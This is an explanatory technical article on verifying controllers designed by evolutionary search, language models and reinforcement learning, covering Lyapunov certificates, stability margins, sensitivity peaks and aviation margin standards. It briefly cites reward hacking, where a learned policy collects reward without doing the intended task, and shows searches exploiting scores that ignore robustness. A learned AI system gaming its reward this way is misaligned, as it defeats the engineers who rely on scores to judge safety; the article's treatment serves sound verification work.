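# Verifying machine-designed controllers and learned policies for safety-critical control

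## Feedback control, machine-designed controllers and what verification has to show

A controller is the rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands to it. Thermostats, autopilots, insulin pumps and power stations all contain one. For most of the history of control engineering, people wrote these rules. Computers now produce many of them, through evolutionary search (which repeatedly varies and selects candidate rules), language models that write program code, or neural network training. Where a failure could kill someone or wreck the machine, people other than the designer need grounds for trusting the controller, and verification provides them.

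### A car that holds its speed

Cruise control, which Chrysler first sold in 1958 according to Caltech's teaching page *Cruise control*, is an example of feedback control. The driver sets a speed, say 20 metres per second. The car is the plant, a term for both the physical system under control and its mathematical model. A sensor measures the car's speed, and the controller compares this measurement with the set speed and adjusts the throttle. A hill is a disturbance, an influence on the plant that the controller does not command. Connecting the plant and controller forms a closed loop, in which speed and throttle affect each other.

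Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, simulate a 1,600 kg car in fourth gear under the law

$$u = 0.5\,(v_{\text{set}} - v) + 0.1 \int (v_{\text{set}} - v)\,dt,$$

where $u$ is the throttle, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and $v$ the speed. The first term pushes harder the further the car falls behind. The second adds up the error over time, so the throttle keeps moving until no error remains. When the simulated road tilts up by 4°, the throttle goes from 0.17 to almost full, the speed error stays under 1 m/s, and the car is back at its set speed after 20 seconds. Nothing in the law refers to the slope or to the weight of the car. On the Caltech page, a law of the same kind brings the car to the right speed within about five seconds even when the car's mass varies by a factor of three.

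Feedback can also cause instability and carry sensor noise into the plant, according to the *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the companion site to a control textbook. Suppose the speed reading arrives a few seconds late and the controller reacts strongly. The throttle is then still open after the car has reached its target speed, so the car overshoots. The correction also comes late, and each swing may be larger than the one before. Stability means that the system returns to its intended state after a disturbance. It is a property of the closed loop, not of the car or the formula alone, so verification has to cover the whole loop.

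On a steeper hill, the throttle can reach its limit. By the notebook's figures, holding 20 m/s takes 17% of full throttle on the flat, about 69% on a 4° slope and about 94% on a 6° slope, which leaves almost no throttle to regain lost speed. While the throttle is at its limit, the integral term keeps growing, an effect called windup, and Murray and Åström add a correction to the control law to deal with it. A calculation that ignores the throttle limit describes the 4° hill well enough but the 6° hill badly.

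### Three ways a machine can design the rule

The Taylor & Francis text *fuzzy control* lists the usual steps of hand design for this problem: model the car, use the model to design a controller, analyse or simulate the closed loop, then implement the control law on a microprocessor and evaluate it, revising the design wherever the results are unsatisfactory. A machine can take over varying amounts of this work.

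The smallest step towards machine design is to keep the engineer's formula and let the machine tune its numbers. The designer supplies the formula, a permitted range for each number, a simulator and a score, such as the time the car needs to recover from a hill. An evolutionary search then tries many sets of numbers, keeps those with the best scores, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. A language model can also propose the numbers while the formula stays fixed. In the spacecraft-docking problem in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026), the thrust is a table of gains multiplied by position and velocity. The language models suggest values for the gains and for an accompanying proof object, but write no controller code.

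Genetic programming also searches over the structure of the control law. It stores each candidate as a tree, with measurements and constants at the tips and operations such as addition or "if greater than" at the forks. The cruise-control law above is a small tree with a plus sign at its root. Mutation replaces one branch of a tree with a new one, crossover swaps branches between two trees, and the better-scoring trees become the parents of the next generation. The designer supplies the building blocks, the simulator and the score, but no formula. The output is an explicit formula or program, often with branches that contribute nothing. The number of possible trees increases very rapidly with tree size.

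Since about 2023 researchers have replaced blind branch-swapping with language models. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, now an old model, on LunarLander, a simulated landing task with eight measurements and four possible engine commands. The model writes ten initial programs, and the evaluator averages each program's reward over ten landings. The programs with the highest averages become parents. The model then reads the parents' code and, in the most successful variant, statistics on how they failed, and writes new programs. The best program has 59 lines, with rules of the form "above height 0.6, if the descent is faster than 1.0, fire the main engine".

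The designer can contribute a lot here. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for hot steel rolling, which presses a slab thinner over a series of passes. The language model was given the full source code of the simulated environment and the reward, and structured notes on the metallurgy of the steel. The search can also cover more than the control law. In *LEMCA* (2026), a language model recombines Python programs that set the controller's operating modes, the sensors it uses in each mode and the rules for switching between them.

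A neural network controller has no readable formula. It passes the measurements through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and the weights determine its behaviour. Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. The network controls a simulated plant, a reward function scores each step, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high total reward become more likely. Many versions also train a second network, the critic, which estimates the reward still to come and so gives the policy a steadier signal to learn from. (Imitation learning instead fits the weights to an expert's recorded commands.) The designer supplies the simulator, the network's size, the reward and the training algorithm, and training produces a file of weights. For the same landing task, Guo and colleagues trained a network of about 10,000 weights.

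*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that NASA and Boeing ran from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15B. Between 2006 and 2008 the aircraft flew with a neural network that kept learning in flight and corrected a conventional control law. The network improved pitch performance under simulated structural damage. With control-surface faults, results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch rate to occasional roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. Validating and verifying adaptive controllers was one of the main aims of NASA's follow-on project.

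### The same criteria, different evidence

The requirements for cruise control apply to the closed loop, regardless of how the control law was designed. The car must return to its set speed after a hill, whether it carries one passenger or five, and must not turn sensor noise into surges. If an evolutionary search arrived at the gains Murray and Åström chose, 0.5 and 0.1, the car would behave identically.

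A hand design, however, usually gives the checker a model, an argument and a reason for each term to start from. Murray and Åström show how to derive the two gains for a simplified model of the car near 20 m/s by choosing how quickly the loop should respond and how strongly it should damp oscillation. A reviewer can follow that derivation and ask whether the real car fits the model.

A controller found by search is scored by its average over simulated cases, and that average can hide a rare disaster. Because the search picks the best of many candidates on those same cases, some of the winner's lead is luck or a good fit to the test set. In the steel study, the best program scored 55.5 on the eight scenarios used in the search, against 41.0 for a simple hand-written rule. On 42 scenarios outside the search's range, it failed to finish the job in five, and it scored below the hand-written rule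 on the two families of scenarios that include those five. The score can also reward the wrong thing. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), lists reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward without doing the intended task, among the standing weaknesses of reinforcement learning.

A reviewer can at least search an explicit program for the missing reasons. Siboni and colleagues read their best program line by line and found a branch labelled "conservative" that can never run, because an earlier line already handles every case that would reach it. A file of 10,000 weights has no such lines to read, and substituting the controller into the plant's equations takes far more algebra. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) states that learned policies do not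 inherently provide rigorous guarantees on closed-loop behaviour. Emami and colleagues add that a solid mathematical basis for stability has often remained out of reach for networks trained without a model of the plant.

A readable program still has to be verified, and the literature on evolved code tends to blur this distinction. Guo and colleagues call their 59-line program formally verifiable and well suited to safety-critical use, but the evidence they report is test performance. The program landed successfully 70% of the time, against 60% for the neural network, with a lower average reward (144 against 214). If they counted successes over the same ten landings used for the average reward, the program's lead is a single landing. A controller that fails three landings in ten is not ready for verification.

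### Testing, proof and certificates

Testing runs the closed loop on chosen cases and observes the result. The cases may be random, typical or deliberately difficult. The survey by Manganaris and colleagues uses "falsification" for a systematic search for a case that violates the requirement. A single failure shows that the closed loop doesn't meet the requirement. Even after a thousand passes, the loop could still fail in an untested case, and a plant with continuous measurements has infinitely many of these.

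A proof covers every case in a stated set, under a stated model. In the pursuit problem of Jain and colleagues, a spacecraft has to close in on a target that can thrust to get away. A simulator can test only some of the target's evasive manoeuvres, but their theorem bounds the remaining distance for all manoeuvres within the target's thrust limit of 0.01 m/s², including those that react to the pursuer. The theorem assumes a linear model of the relative motion and no limit on the pursuer's thrust, although a real pursuer's thrust is limited.

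Proofs about controllers often take the form of a certificate, a mathematical object whose stated conditions a checker can test and which, if they hold, imply the property wanted. The classic one is the Lyapunov function, an energy-like function $V$ of the state. *LLM2Cert* (2026) restates the textbook conditions: $V$ is zero at the intended state, positive everywhere else in some neighbourhood, and falling along every motion of the closed loop there. Then the system settles at the intended state, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. (If $V$ merely never rises, the system stays near the intended state but need not return to it.)

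A simpler control law for the car can be verified by hand. It sets the throttle to 0.169, which balances drag on a flat road at 20 m/s, plus 0.5 times the shortfall in speed. If $x$ is the speed minus 20, Murray and Åström's model with this law reduces to $dx/dt = -0.67x$ near 20 m/s. The function $V = x^2$ then changes at the rate $2x \cdot dx/dt = -1.34x^2$, which is negative for every $x$ except zero, so $V$ is a certificate. This calculation covers every speed error in the reduced model, which no number of simulated drives could do.

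That algebra assumes that the throttle can take any value the formula gives. The formula gives a negative throttle once the car is about 0.34 m/s too fast, and more than full throttle once it is about 1.7 m/s too slow. The proof therefore needs a region of states to which it applies, usually all states with $V$ below some level, because a state that starts inside such a set cannot leave it while $V$ is falling. Here the level $V \leq 0.11$ works, which covers speed errors of up to a third of a metre per second. The real car recovers from much larger errors, since full throttle also speeds it up. The set of all starting states from which the loop returns is its region of attraction, and a certified region is often only a part of it. A better certificate can enlarge the certified part without changing the controller, and a failed search for a certificate does not show that the loop is unstable.

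A certificate is usually much harder to find than to check, so a reviewer who trusts the checker can accept one from any source, including an evolutionary search or a language model.

A proof covers only the requirements someone has specified. Siboni and colleagues ran an automated audit on all 174 of their steel-rolling programs. Z3, a solver that reasons about whole ranges of values, proved three safety requirements for every program and every valid input, including that the rolls never press the slab below its target thickness. The audit also ran each program on 207 test inputs. The best program passed them all, although it violates one of the requirements checked only by testing. Its worst fault was one that no requirement covered. In a run with a 2 mm target and a maximum permitted reduction of 3.4 mm, the slab reached 5.400015 mm. The final pass needed a reduction of 3.400015 mm, so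 the finishing rule did not apply. Another rule set a reduction of 0.5 mm, which the simulator ignores as too small, and the same step repeated until the run ended. The program never pressed the slab below its target, as Z3 had proved, but none of the audit's eleven requirements obliged it to make progress. One more line of specification would have exposed the stall.

### The order of work

Verification starts with requirements, before anyone examines a control law. The engineer writes down which states and disturbances to consider, what the loop must achieve and must never do, and how much the plant may differ from its model. For stability, the engineer expresses that allowed difference as a number, such as a stability margin (how far the loop's gain, phase or delay can shift before the loop becomes unstable) or a ceiling on the sensitivity function, whose peak measures how near the loop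 is to instability.

The next step is to check the control law itself against those requirements, using proof for the properties and regions where a proof method exists and tests for the rest, and to record which was used for each.

The engineer then checks the assumptions, including whether the real actuator saturates where the model does not, whether measurements arrive late, and whether the checking tool itself is correct. An early version of the steel audit "proved" one requirement for 63 programs, including the best one, because its translator had kept outdated values for code it could not translate. Even a sound checker confirms only the statement it is given, and Jain and colleagues leave the theorem statements and modelling assumptions to human review.

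In the final step, approval, a safety authority or the organisation that will operate the machine judges whether the evidence is enough for this use. It also decides whether a simpler trusted controller must be ready to take over in states that no proof or test has covered.

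## Turning stability, robustness and sensitivity into numerical requirements

The loop transfer function $L$ determines whether a linear loop is stable and by what margin. Suppose an engineer cuts the loop where the command enters the plant and feeds a sine wave into the plant side of the cut. After the starting transients die away, a sine wave of the same frequency arrives at the other side, usually with a different amplitude and phase. At each frequency $\omega$, in radians per second, the complex number $L(j\omega)$ records both changes, where $j$ is the imaginary unit. Its magnitude is the gain, the ratio of the arriving amplitude to the injected one, and its angle is the phase shift in degrees. By convention, $L$ leaves out the sign reversal that comes from subtracting the measurement from the target.

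Neural policies and most evolved programs are nonlinear. If such a controller is smooth, the engineer approximates it near a steady operating condition by its slope there, and the resulting $L$ describes small motions around that condition. A program that only switches engines on and off, like the 59-line lander, has no useful slope, so its requirements have to be defined on simulated responses.

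The loop used as an example here is

$$L(s) = \frac{k}{s(s+1)^2}.$$

The controller is a constant gain $k$. The plant integrates the controller's command, in series with two lags of one second each. Setting $s = j\omega$ gives the frequency response.

The closed-loop poles are the solutions of $1 + L(s) = 0$, which here means $s(s+1)^2 + k = 0$. Each pole $p$ contributes a term $e^{pt}$ to the motion after a disturbance, and the loop is stable if every pole has a negative real part. For $k = 0.5$ the poles are $-1.57$ and $-0.22 \pm 0.52j$, so every disturbance dies out. For $k = 2$ the equation factors into $(s+2)(s^2+1) = 0$, and the poles at $\pm j$ make the loop oscillate forever. For $k > 2$ the oscillation grows. The poles show whether the modelled loop is stable, but not how large an error in the model would change that result.

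### Gain, phase and delay margin

Instability begins when a closed-loop pole reaches the imaginary axis, which happens when $L(j\omega) = -1$ at some frequency. A sine wave at that frequency then returns unchanged after one trip round the loop, so it sustains itself. The classical margins measure how large a single change, such as in gain or phase, must be to cause this.

The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, define it with an upper and a lower limit, because feedback that is too weak can't stabilize a plant that is unstable on its own. In the example the phase is $-90° - 2\arctan\omega$, which reaches $-180°$ at $\omega = 1$. The gain there is $k/2$, so the upper limit is $2/k$, which is 4 for $k = 0.5$ and 1.33 for $k = 1.5$. Engineers usually quote gains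 in decibels, $20\log_{10}$ of the factor, which makes these 12 dB and 2.5 dB. The lower limit is zero, because this loop stays stable at any smaller positive gain.

The phase margin is the extra phase shift the loop can tolerate at unchanged gain. In the example, the gain equals 1 where $\omega(1+\omega^2) = k$. For $k = 0.5$, this occurs at 0.424 rad/s, where the phase is $-135.9°$, so the margin before $-180°$ is 44°. For $k = 1.5$, it occurs at 0.861 rad/s, and the margin is 8.5°.

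A delay of $\tau$ seconds shifts the phase at frequency $\omega$ by $\omega\tau$ radians. The delay margin is therefore the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency at which the gain is 1. If the gain passes through 1 several times, the delay margin is the smallest such ratio. The slower loop tolerates $0.769/0.424 = 1.8$ s of extra delay and the faster one 0.17 s. A sensor filter and a slow computer could together add 0.17 s of delay.

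### The sensitivity function and its peak

The sensitivity function is $S = 1/(1+L)$. A disturbance at frequency $\omega$ that would move the plant's output by one unit without feedback moves it by $|S(j\omega)|$ units with feedback, so feedback reduces the effect of disturbances where $|S|$ is below 1 and amplifies it where $|S|$ is above 1. The Nyquist curve plots $L(j\omega)$ in the complex plane, and $|1+L|$ is the distance from this curve to the point $-1$. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) explains that $|S|$ is the reciprocal of that distance. The peak of $|S|$ over all frequencies, $M_s$, is therefore large when the curve passes close to $-1$.

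One number thus bounds two margins. *Limitations for SISO systems*, a set of teaching notes on loops with one input and one output, starts from the shortest distance to $-1$, which is $1/M_s$. If $\alpha_1$ is the distance from $-1$ to the point where the curve crosses the negative real axis, the gain margin is $1/(1-\alpha_1)$. If $\alpha_2$ is the distance from $-1$ to the point where the curve crosses the unit circle, the phase margin is $2\arcsin(\alpha_2/2)$. Neither distance can be shorter than $1/M_s$, so

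$$\text{gain margin} \ge \frac{M_s}{M_s - 1}, \qquad \text{phase margin} \ge 2\arcsin\frac{1}{2M_s}.$$

The first bound is for increases in gain. For decreases, the loop stays stable at least down to $M_s/(M_s+1)$ of its nominal gain.

In the example, $M_s$ is 1.84 for $k = 0.5$, which guarantees a gain margin of at least 2.2 and a phase margin of at least 31°. The actual margins are 4 and 44°. For $k = 1.5$, $M_s$ is 7.85 and the guaranteed margins are only 1.15 and 7°. Designers commonly ask for an $M_s$ between 1.3 and 2, and a value of 2 guarantees a gain margin of at least 2 (6 dB) and a phase margin of at least 29°. However, a loop can have good gain and phase margins and still have a large $M_s$.

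### What no search can remove

Chen, in *2 principles of feedback design*, gives the standard form of Bode's integral theorem. If $L$ and $S$ are rational and stable, and $L$ has at least two more poles than zeros, then

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = 0.$$

The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas cancel on this scale. Suppressing disturbances more at some frequencies therefore means amplifying them more at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. In theory, a loop with only one more pole than zeros is exempt from this balance. Mechanical systems are rarely exempt in practice, because their gain usually falls off faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies. The integrator in the example does not change the result, but a plant that is unstable without feedback does. The integral then equals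 $\pi$ times the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles, so amplification must outweigh suppression.

In the example, solving $|1+L| = 1$ gives $\omega = \sqrt{k}/2$. Feedback suppresses disturbances below that frequency and amplifies them above it. Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 1.5 moves this border from 0.35 to 0.61 rad/s, but also raises $M_s$ from 1.84 to 7.85, with a narrow peak near 0.9 rad/s. A more elaborate controller could spread the same amplification over a wider band, provided the model can be trusted there. An evolutionary search can change where the amplification occurs, but it cannot find a linear controller without any. For a smooth nonlinear law, the theorem applies to the linearised loop at each operating point.

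### Changing gain and phase together

A real plant differs from its model in gain and phase at once. Seiler and colleagues compare measured frequency responses of many hard disk drives with a simple design model. The model fits up to 2 or 3 rad/s on their normalised scale, but above that the drives' gain and phase both deviate from it. The classical gain and phase margins each cover a change in only one of the two.

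The disk margin covers both. Multiply $L$ by a complex number $f$, whose magnitude is a change in gain and whose angle is a change in phase, and let $f$ range over the set

$$f = \frac{1 + \delta/2}{1 - \delta/2}, \qquad |\delta| < \alpha,$$

where $\delta$ is any complex number of size less than $\alpha$. The disk margin is the largest $\alpha$ for which the loop stays stable for every such $f$. Seiler and colleagues treat a wider family, with a second parameter that favours gain increases over decreases or the reverse, and this is its balanced member.

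The formula for the disk margin takes two steps. Instability begins where $1 + fL = 0$. Substituting $f$ and rearranging turns this into $(S - \tfrac12)\,\delta = 1$, so the smallest dangerous $\delta$ belongs to the frequency where $|S - \tfrac12|$ is largest, and

$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{1}{\max_\omega |S(j\omega) - \tfrac12|}.$$

A disk margin of $\alpha = 2/3$ means that the loop stays stable under any gain factor between 0.5 and 2, any phase shift up to 37°, and any combination of the two inside the disk. For the disk margin alone to guarantee a 45° phase margin, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.83. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.68 for $k = 0.5$ and 0.13 for $k = 1.5$.

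Seiler and colleagues also give a seventh-order loop that shows why this matters for machine design. It passes by the usual standards, with a phase margin of 45° and a gain that can fall to 0.2 or rise to 2.1 times its nominal value without instability. But evaluating their formula at about 2.35 rad/s gives $L = -0.906 - 0.076j$, which is only 0.12 away from $-1$. A 10% gain increase combined with about 5° of extra phase lag puts a closed-loop pole on the imaginary axis. The classical margins miss this because the phase margin is measured only where the gain is exactly 1 and the gain margin only where the phase is exactly $-180°$, while at this frequency the gain is 0.91 and the phase is $-175°$.

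Seiler and colleagues point out that engineers who shaped loops by hand, with a few adjustable terms, seldom produced a loop that had good gain and phase margins but a Nyquist curve passing close to $-1$. An optimiser working on a rich class of controllers can raise both margins while the curve bends closer to $-1$ between the two points where they are measured. A requirement for an evolved controller should therefore include $M_s$ or a disk margin as well as the gain and phase margins.

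Margins measured one loop at a time can also miss instability caused by small changes in several loops at once. Seiler and colleagues give the example of a simplified spinning satellite with two inputs and two outputs. When one loop is opened and the other stays closed, each has an unlimited gain margin and a phase margin of 90°. But if the gain of one input falls by 10% while the other rises by 10%, the satellite becomes unstable. Its closed-loop characteristic equation is a quadratic in $s$ whose constant term must be positive for stability, and these changes move that term from 1 to $-0.01$. The multi-loop disk margin accounts for such changes by letting the two inputs vary independently. It is 0.0997, which guarantees stability only for gain factors between 0.905 and 1.105.

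### Where a search for speed ends up

Suppose a search varies only $k$ in the example and the score is the time the output takes to first reach a new target.

| | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reach the target | 4.5 s | 2.3 s |
| Overshoot beyond the target | 25% | 74% |
| Time for the swings to shrink to a tenth | 11 s | 42 s |
| Gain margin | 4 (12 dB) | 1.33 (2.5 dB) |
| Phase margin | 44° | 8.5° |
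| Delay margin | 1.8 s | 0.17 s |
| Peak sensitivity $M_s$ | 1.84 | 7.85 |
| Disk margin | 0.68 | 0.13 |

The second loop is better on this score by a factor of almost two, but it would become unstable if the plant's gain were a third higher than the model's. The search could also go further, because the score doesn't penalize instability. At $k = 2.5$ the loop is unstable even in the model, yet its output reaches the target in 1.8 s and then oscillates with growing amplitude.

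A better score, the squared error integrated over all time, solves only part of the problem. For this loop it equals $(3k+2)/(2k(2-k))$, which goes to infinity as $k$ approaches 2, so a search that uses it keeps away from instability. But the minimum is at $k = 2/3$, where the gain margin is 3 and the phase margin is only 35°, ten degrees less than flight control engineers normally expect. The search would still deliver this loop, because the score contains no information about errors in the model.

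### Where 6 dB and 45 degrees come from

The familiar gain and phase margins of 6 dB and 45° go back to a US military specification for the flight control systems of piloted aircraft. Its 1975 edition, MIL-F-9490D, set margins by the frequency of the motion and by airspeed. Within the normal range of operating speeds, it required ±6 dB and ±45° for motions between 0.06 Hz and the first bending mode of the airframe. Below 0.06 Hz it required only ±4.5 dB and ±30°. At and above the first bending mode, where models are less accurate, it required ±8 dB and ±60°. At the aircraft's limit speed each pair dropped one step, for instance from 6 dB and 45° to 4.5 dB and 30°. At 15% above the limit speed the loop only had to be stable at its nominal gain and phase.

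The drafters chose these numbers from the range that earlier successful aircraft had used, rather than deriving them from theory, and regarded them as the minimum for largely trouble-free service. They also allowed a contractor to replace the table with an analysis of the tolerances expected in the particular aircraft, including those due to wear, manufacturing and poorly known dynamics, as long as the resulting margins were at least half those in the table.

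The next edition, the Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (MIL-DTL-9490E, 2008), has been inactive for new designs since its publication. It refers designers of new aircraft to an industry standard, SAE-AS94900.

In the United States, the *Code of Federal Regulations* requires transport aircraft to have "a proper margin of stability" up to the design dive speed where control systems interact with a flexing airframe (14 CFR 25.629), but it doesn't specify that margin in decibels or degrees. The FAA gives numbers in an advisory circular, *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), which describes one acceptable way to comply. For structural modes, the circular specifies a gain margin of at least 6 dB and, separately, a phase margin of at least ±60° in any single feedback loop at speeds up to the design dive speed. Above that speed, the margins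 may decrease steadily to zero at the edge of the required envelope. The circular is not binding, but an applicant who uses other criteria should justify them. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) cite Part 25 and describe gain and phase margins as part of the FAA's regulations, which overstates what the rule contains, at least for structural modes.

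A civil requirement of 45° of phase margin for an aircraft's slower motions is an industry practice taken from the military table, while 60° is FAA guidance for structural vibration. Both documents call for varying one loop at a time, a test that the spinning satellite passes. An engineer who uses their figures for a controller with several loops needs to add a multi-loop margin.

### Penalty or hard constraint

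There are two ways to bring such a figure into an evolutionary search or into training. One is a penalty proportional to the shortfall. In the example, the search could minimize the time to reach the target plus a weight times the number of degrees by which the phase margin falls short of 45°. The loop with $k = 1.5$ saves about 2.1 s and gives up about 35.5° of margin. If the weight is below about 0.06 s per degree, the search still picks this fragile loop, and above that it picks the other one. The requirement sets only the 45° minimum, so it doesn't determine the right weight. A penalty therefore only steers the search, and the engineer has to check the winner separately.

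A hard constraint on phase margin prevents a design from gaining speed by falling below the required margin. Among the values of $k$ that give at least 45°, $k = 0.485$ is the fastest and reaches the target in about 4.6 s. The loop with $k = 0.5$ misses the constraint by one degree.

The simplest way to enforce a constraint in an evolutionary search is to discard every candidate that violates it, but early in the search this may eliminate the whole population. A common remedy is to rank violators below all compliant candidates and order them by the size of their violation, so that the search moves first towards compliance and only then towards performance.

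Because reinforcement learning changes the weights only slightly at each update, a controller that loses its certified margin can be replaced by a similar one that has it. Junnarkar and colleagues alternate two steps. The first is an ordinary update to improve the reward. If the disk margin can no longer be certified after that, the second solves an optimisation problem to find a nearby controller whose margin can be certified. They tested this in simulation on a cart carrying a flexible rod, requiring a disk margin of 0.353, which guarantees a gain margin of about 3 dB and a phase margin of about 20°. Over three training runs each, the unconstrained networks reached a reward of about 3,000 out of a possible 4,000, the network with the guaranteed margin about 2,250, and a linear controller trained to the same margin about 1,500.

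The constraint thus reduced the network's reward by about a quarter, but the reward was still well above the linear law's. The required margin was about half the customary one in decibels and less than half in degrees, and a stricter requirement would probably reduce the reward further. Training used the flexible rod, but the margin was computed on a simplified model with a rigid one, so the guarantee holds for the flexible rod only to the extent that the difference between the two fits inside the disk.

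### What to write down before the search starts

A margin describes one loop under one set of conditions, so a numerical requirement starts with the operating range. For transport aircraft, *14 C.F.R. Subpart B* requires applicants to show stability at each altitude up to the maximum expected in operation. They also have to systematically investigate each probable combination of weight and centre of gravity, unless compliance can reasonably be inferred from the combinations already examined. A search therefore has to evaluate each candidate controller on a list of plants and take the worst value over the list as its margin.

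Performance also needs numerical requirements, or the search can satisfy the margins with a sluggish controller. These requirements usually take the form used in the military specification *MIL-DTL-9490E*. For automatic flight control functions, it sets a damping ratio of at least 0.3 for motions other than structural vibration. It also requires an attitude-hold mode to keep pitch within half a degree in smooth air and the typical (root-mean-square) deviation in specified turbulence to 5° or less. The damping ratio of a pair of oscillating poles is the size of their real part divided by their distance from zero. It is 0.38 for the example with $k = 0.5$ and 0.06 with $k = 1.5$, so the damping requirement alone would have excluded the faster loop.

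Actuator limits belong on the list because the margin formulas, like the algebra for the cruise control, leave them out. When the target jumps by one unit, the controller in the example commands $k$ units. If $k = 1.5$ and the actuator can deliver only one unit, the loop starts out saturated, a condition its margins do not describe. A saturated actuator behaves roughly like a reduced gain. That is harmless for a plant that is stable at any lower gain, but dangerous for one that needs feedback to stay stable, so for the second kind the lower gain limit is the one to specify. The list should include how fast the actuator can move as well as how far.

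Feedback also passes sensor noise to the actuator. In the example, the transfer function from noise to command is $-kS$. Its peak magnitude is 0.92 for the first loop and 11.8 for the second, so the second loop would amplify noise near 0.9 rad/s almost twelve times. A noise-free simulation would not show this amplification. The requirement can limit either the peak or the actuator's movement in a simulation with realistic noise.

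The last two items on the list are the total delay from sensor to actuator and the frequency up to which the model is reliable. The simulated loop should include the delay, so that the delay margin measures how much further, unexpected delay the loop can tolerate. The loop gain should cross 1 below the frequency limit, since Seiler and colleagues warn that a 45° phase margin is enough only where the model is fairly accurate. Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 1.5 doubles the crossover frequency. If the two one-second lags were only a rough description above 0.5 rad/s, the faster loop's already small phase margin would be computed from a part of the model that nobody had checked.

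## Verifying an evolved controller

An evolutionary search produces a control law and a score. Because the law is a formula, a block diagram or a program, an engineer can check it in the same ways as a hand-written one, starting with the easiest checks. The engineer simplifies the expression, looks for operations that can cause errors, and confirms that the target state is an equilibrium, a state in which the closed loop can rest. The engineer then linearises the loop at that state to find its eigenvalues and margins. If the law passes these checks, it is worth starting the harder search for a Lyapunov function.

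An invented example can go through every step. A mass slides without friction, $x_1$ is its distance from the target, $x_2$ its velocity, and the controller sets its acceleration $u$. With a dot for the rate of change,

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = u.$$

Suppose genetic programming returns the tree

$$u = (x_1 x_1 - 1)\,x_2 - x_1\,(x_2 \,\%\, x_2).$$

The sign % stands for protected division, which returns 1 whenever the denominator is zero. Genetic programming commonly uses it so that division by zero doesn't halt the simulation.

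### Simplifying the expression

Under that convention $x_2 \,\%\, x_2$ equals 1 everywhere, and the tree reduces to

$$u = -x_1 - x_2 + x_1^2 x_2.$$

The first two terms act as a spring and a damper. The third weakens the damper when the mass is far from the target. A computer algebra system that assumes ordinary division gives the same formula, but the tree and the formula are interchangeable only if the machine's software also uses protected division. If it doesn't, the tree computes zero divided by zero whenever the mass is at rest, including in the target state. It is safer to install and verify the simplified formula.

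Real evolved control laws can be simplified a lot. In *Automatic Synthesis of Both the Topology and Tuning*, Keane, Yu and Koza evolved one controller formula for six standard industrial plants. The run went through 21.8 million candidates in about 41 hours on 1,000 processors. The winning program fed its own output back into itself and had five subroutines, three of which were never called. It simplified to a PID controller, the most common type in industry, which adds a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. Engineers have been developing methods for checking PID controllers for decades.

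The simplified formula also shows where the law stops working. Its derivative gain is $T_r \ln K_u$, where $T_r$ is a time constant of the plant and $K_u$ is its ultimate gain, the gain at which feedback makes the plant oscillate. The logarithm is negative when $K_u$ is below 1. One of the six plants, $1/(s+1)^3$, has $K_u = 8$. A plant ten times as sensitive, $10/(s+1)^3$, has $K_u = 0.8$, so the formula gives it a derivative term with the wrong sign. Scores on the six plants could not have revealed this, because all six have a steady-state gain of 1, which keeps $K_u$ above 1.

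### Divisions, jumps and hidden derivatives

The next step is to check each operation in the controller. A division is dangerous wherever its denominator can reach zero. An "if" can make the command jump. A derivative amplifies noise in proportion to frequency, and it can be hidden in the formula. For example, if the mass has only a position sensor, the software has to obtain $x_2$ by differentiating $x_1$, so the damping term is a derivative.

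The best-documented case of a hidden derivative concerns John Koza, who developed genetic programming into a general design method. Koza, Keane and colleagues (1999), in *Automatic creation of both the topology and parameters for a robust controller*, evolved a controller for the plant

$$G(s) = \frac{K}{(\tau s + 1)^2},$$

two identical lags in series. The gain $K$ can lie anywhere from 1 to 2 and the time constant $\tau$ from 0.5 to 1. They compared the result with a PID controller from a textbook, using the integral of time-weighted absolute error (ITAE), which multiplies each error by the time elapsed so that late errors cost more. They reported that the evolved controller was more than twice as good on this measure, needed two-thirds of the rise time and suppressed disturbances at the plant input ten times better. Besides the usual PID terms, it contained a second derivative. For a plant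 with three lags, Koza, Keane and colleagues (1999) claimed even more in a separate paper: an ITAE 7.2 times better than a published PID controller's and half its rise time.

In *A Comparison of Genetic Programming and Genetic Algorithms*, Soltoggio (2004) rebuilt the two-lag controller and simulated it alongside the textbook one. The claimed gains were real, as the first two columns show for $K = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

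| | Textbook PID | Evolved controller | Retuned PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise time (ms) | 391 | 239 | 210 |
| Settling time (ms) | 629 | 417 | 326 |
| ITAE (mV·s²) | 49.0 | 19.8 | 13.5 |
| Deviation after a disturbance (mV) | 6.0 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Largest command (V) | 8.6 | 19.4 | 36.0 |
| Fastest change of command (V/s) | 460 | 1,927 | 8,761 |
| Bandwidth from feedback signal to output (rad/s) | 57.6 | 3,070 | 435 |

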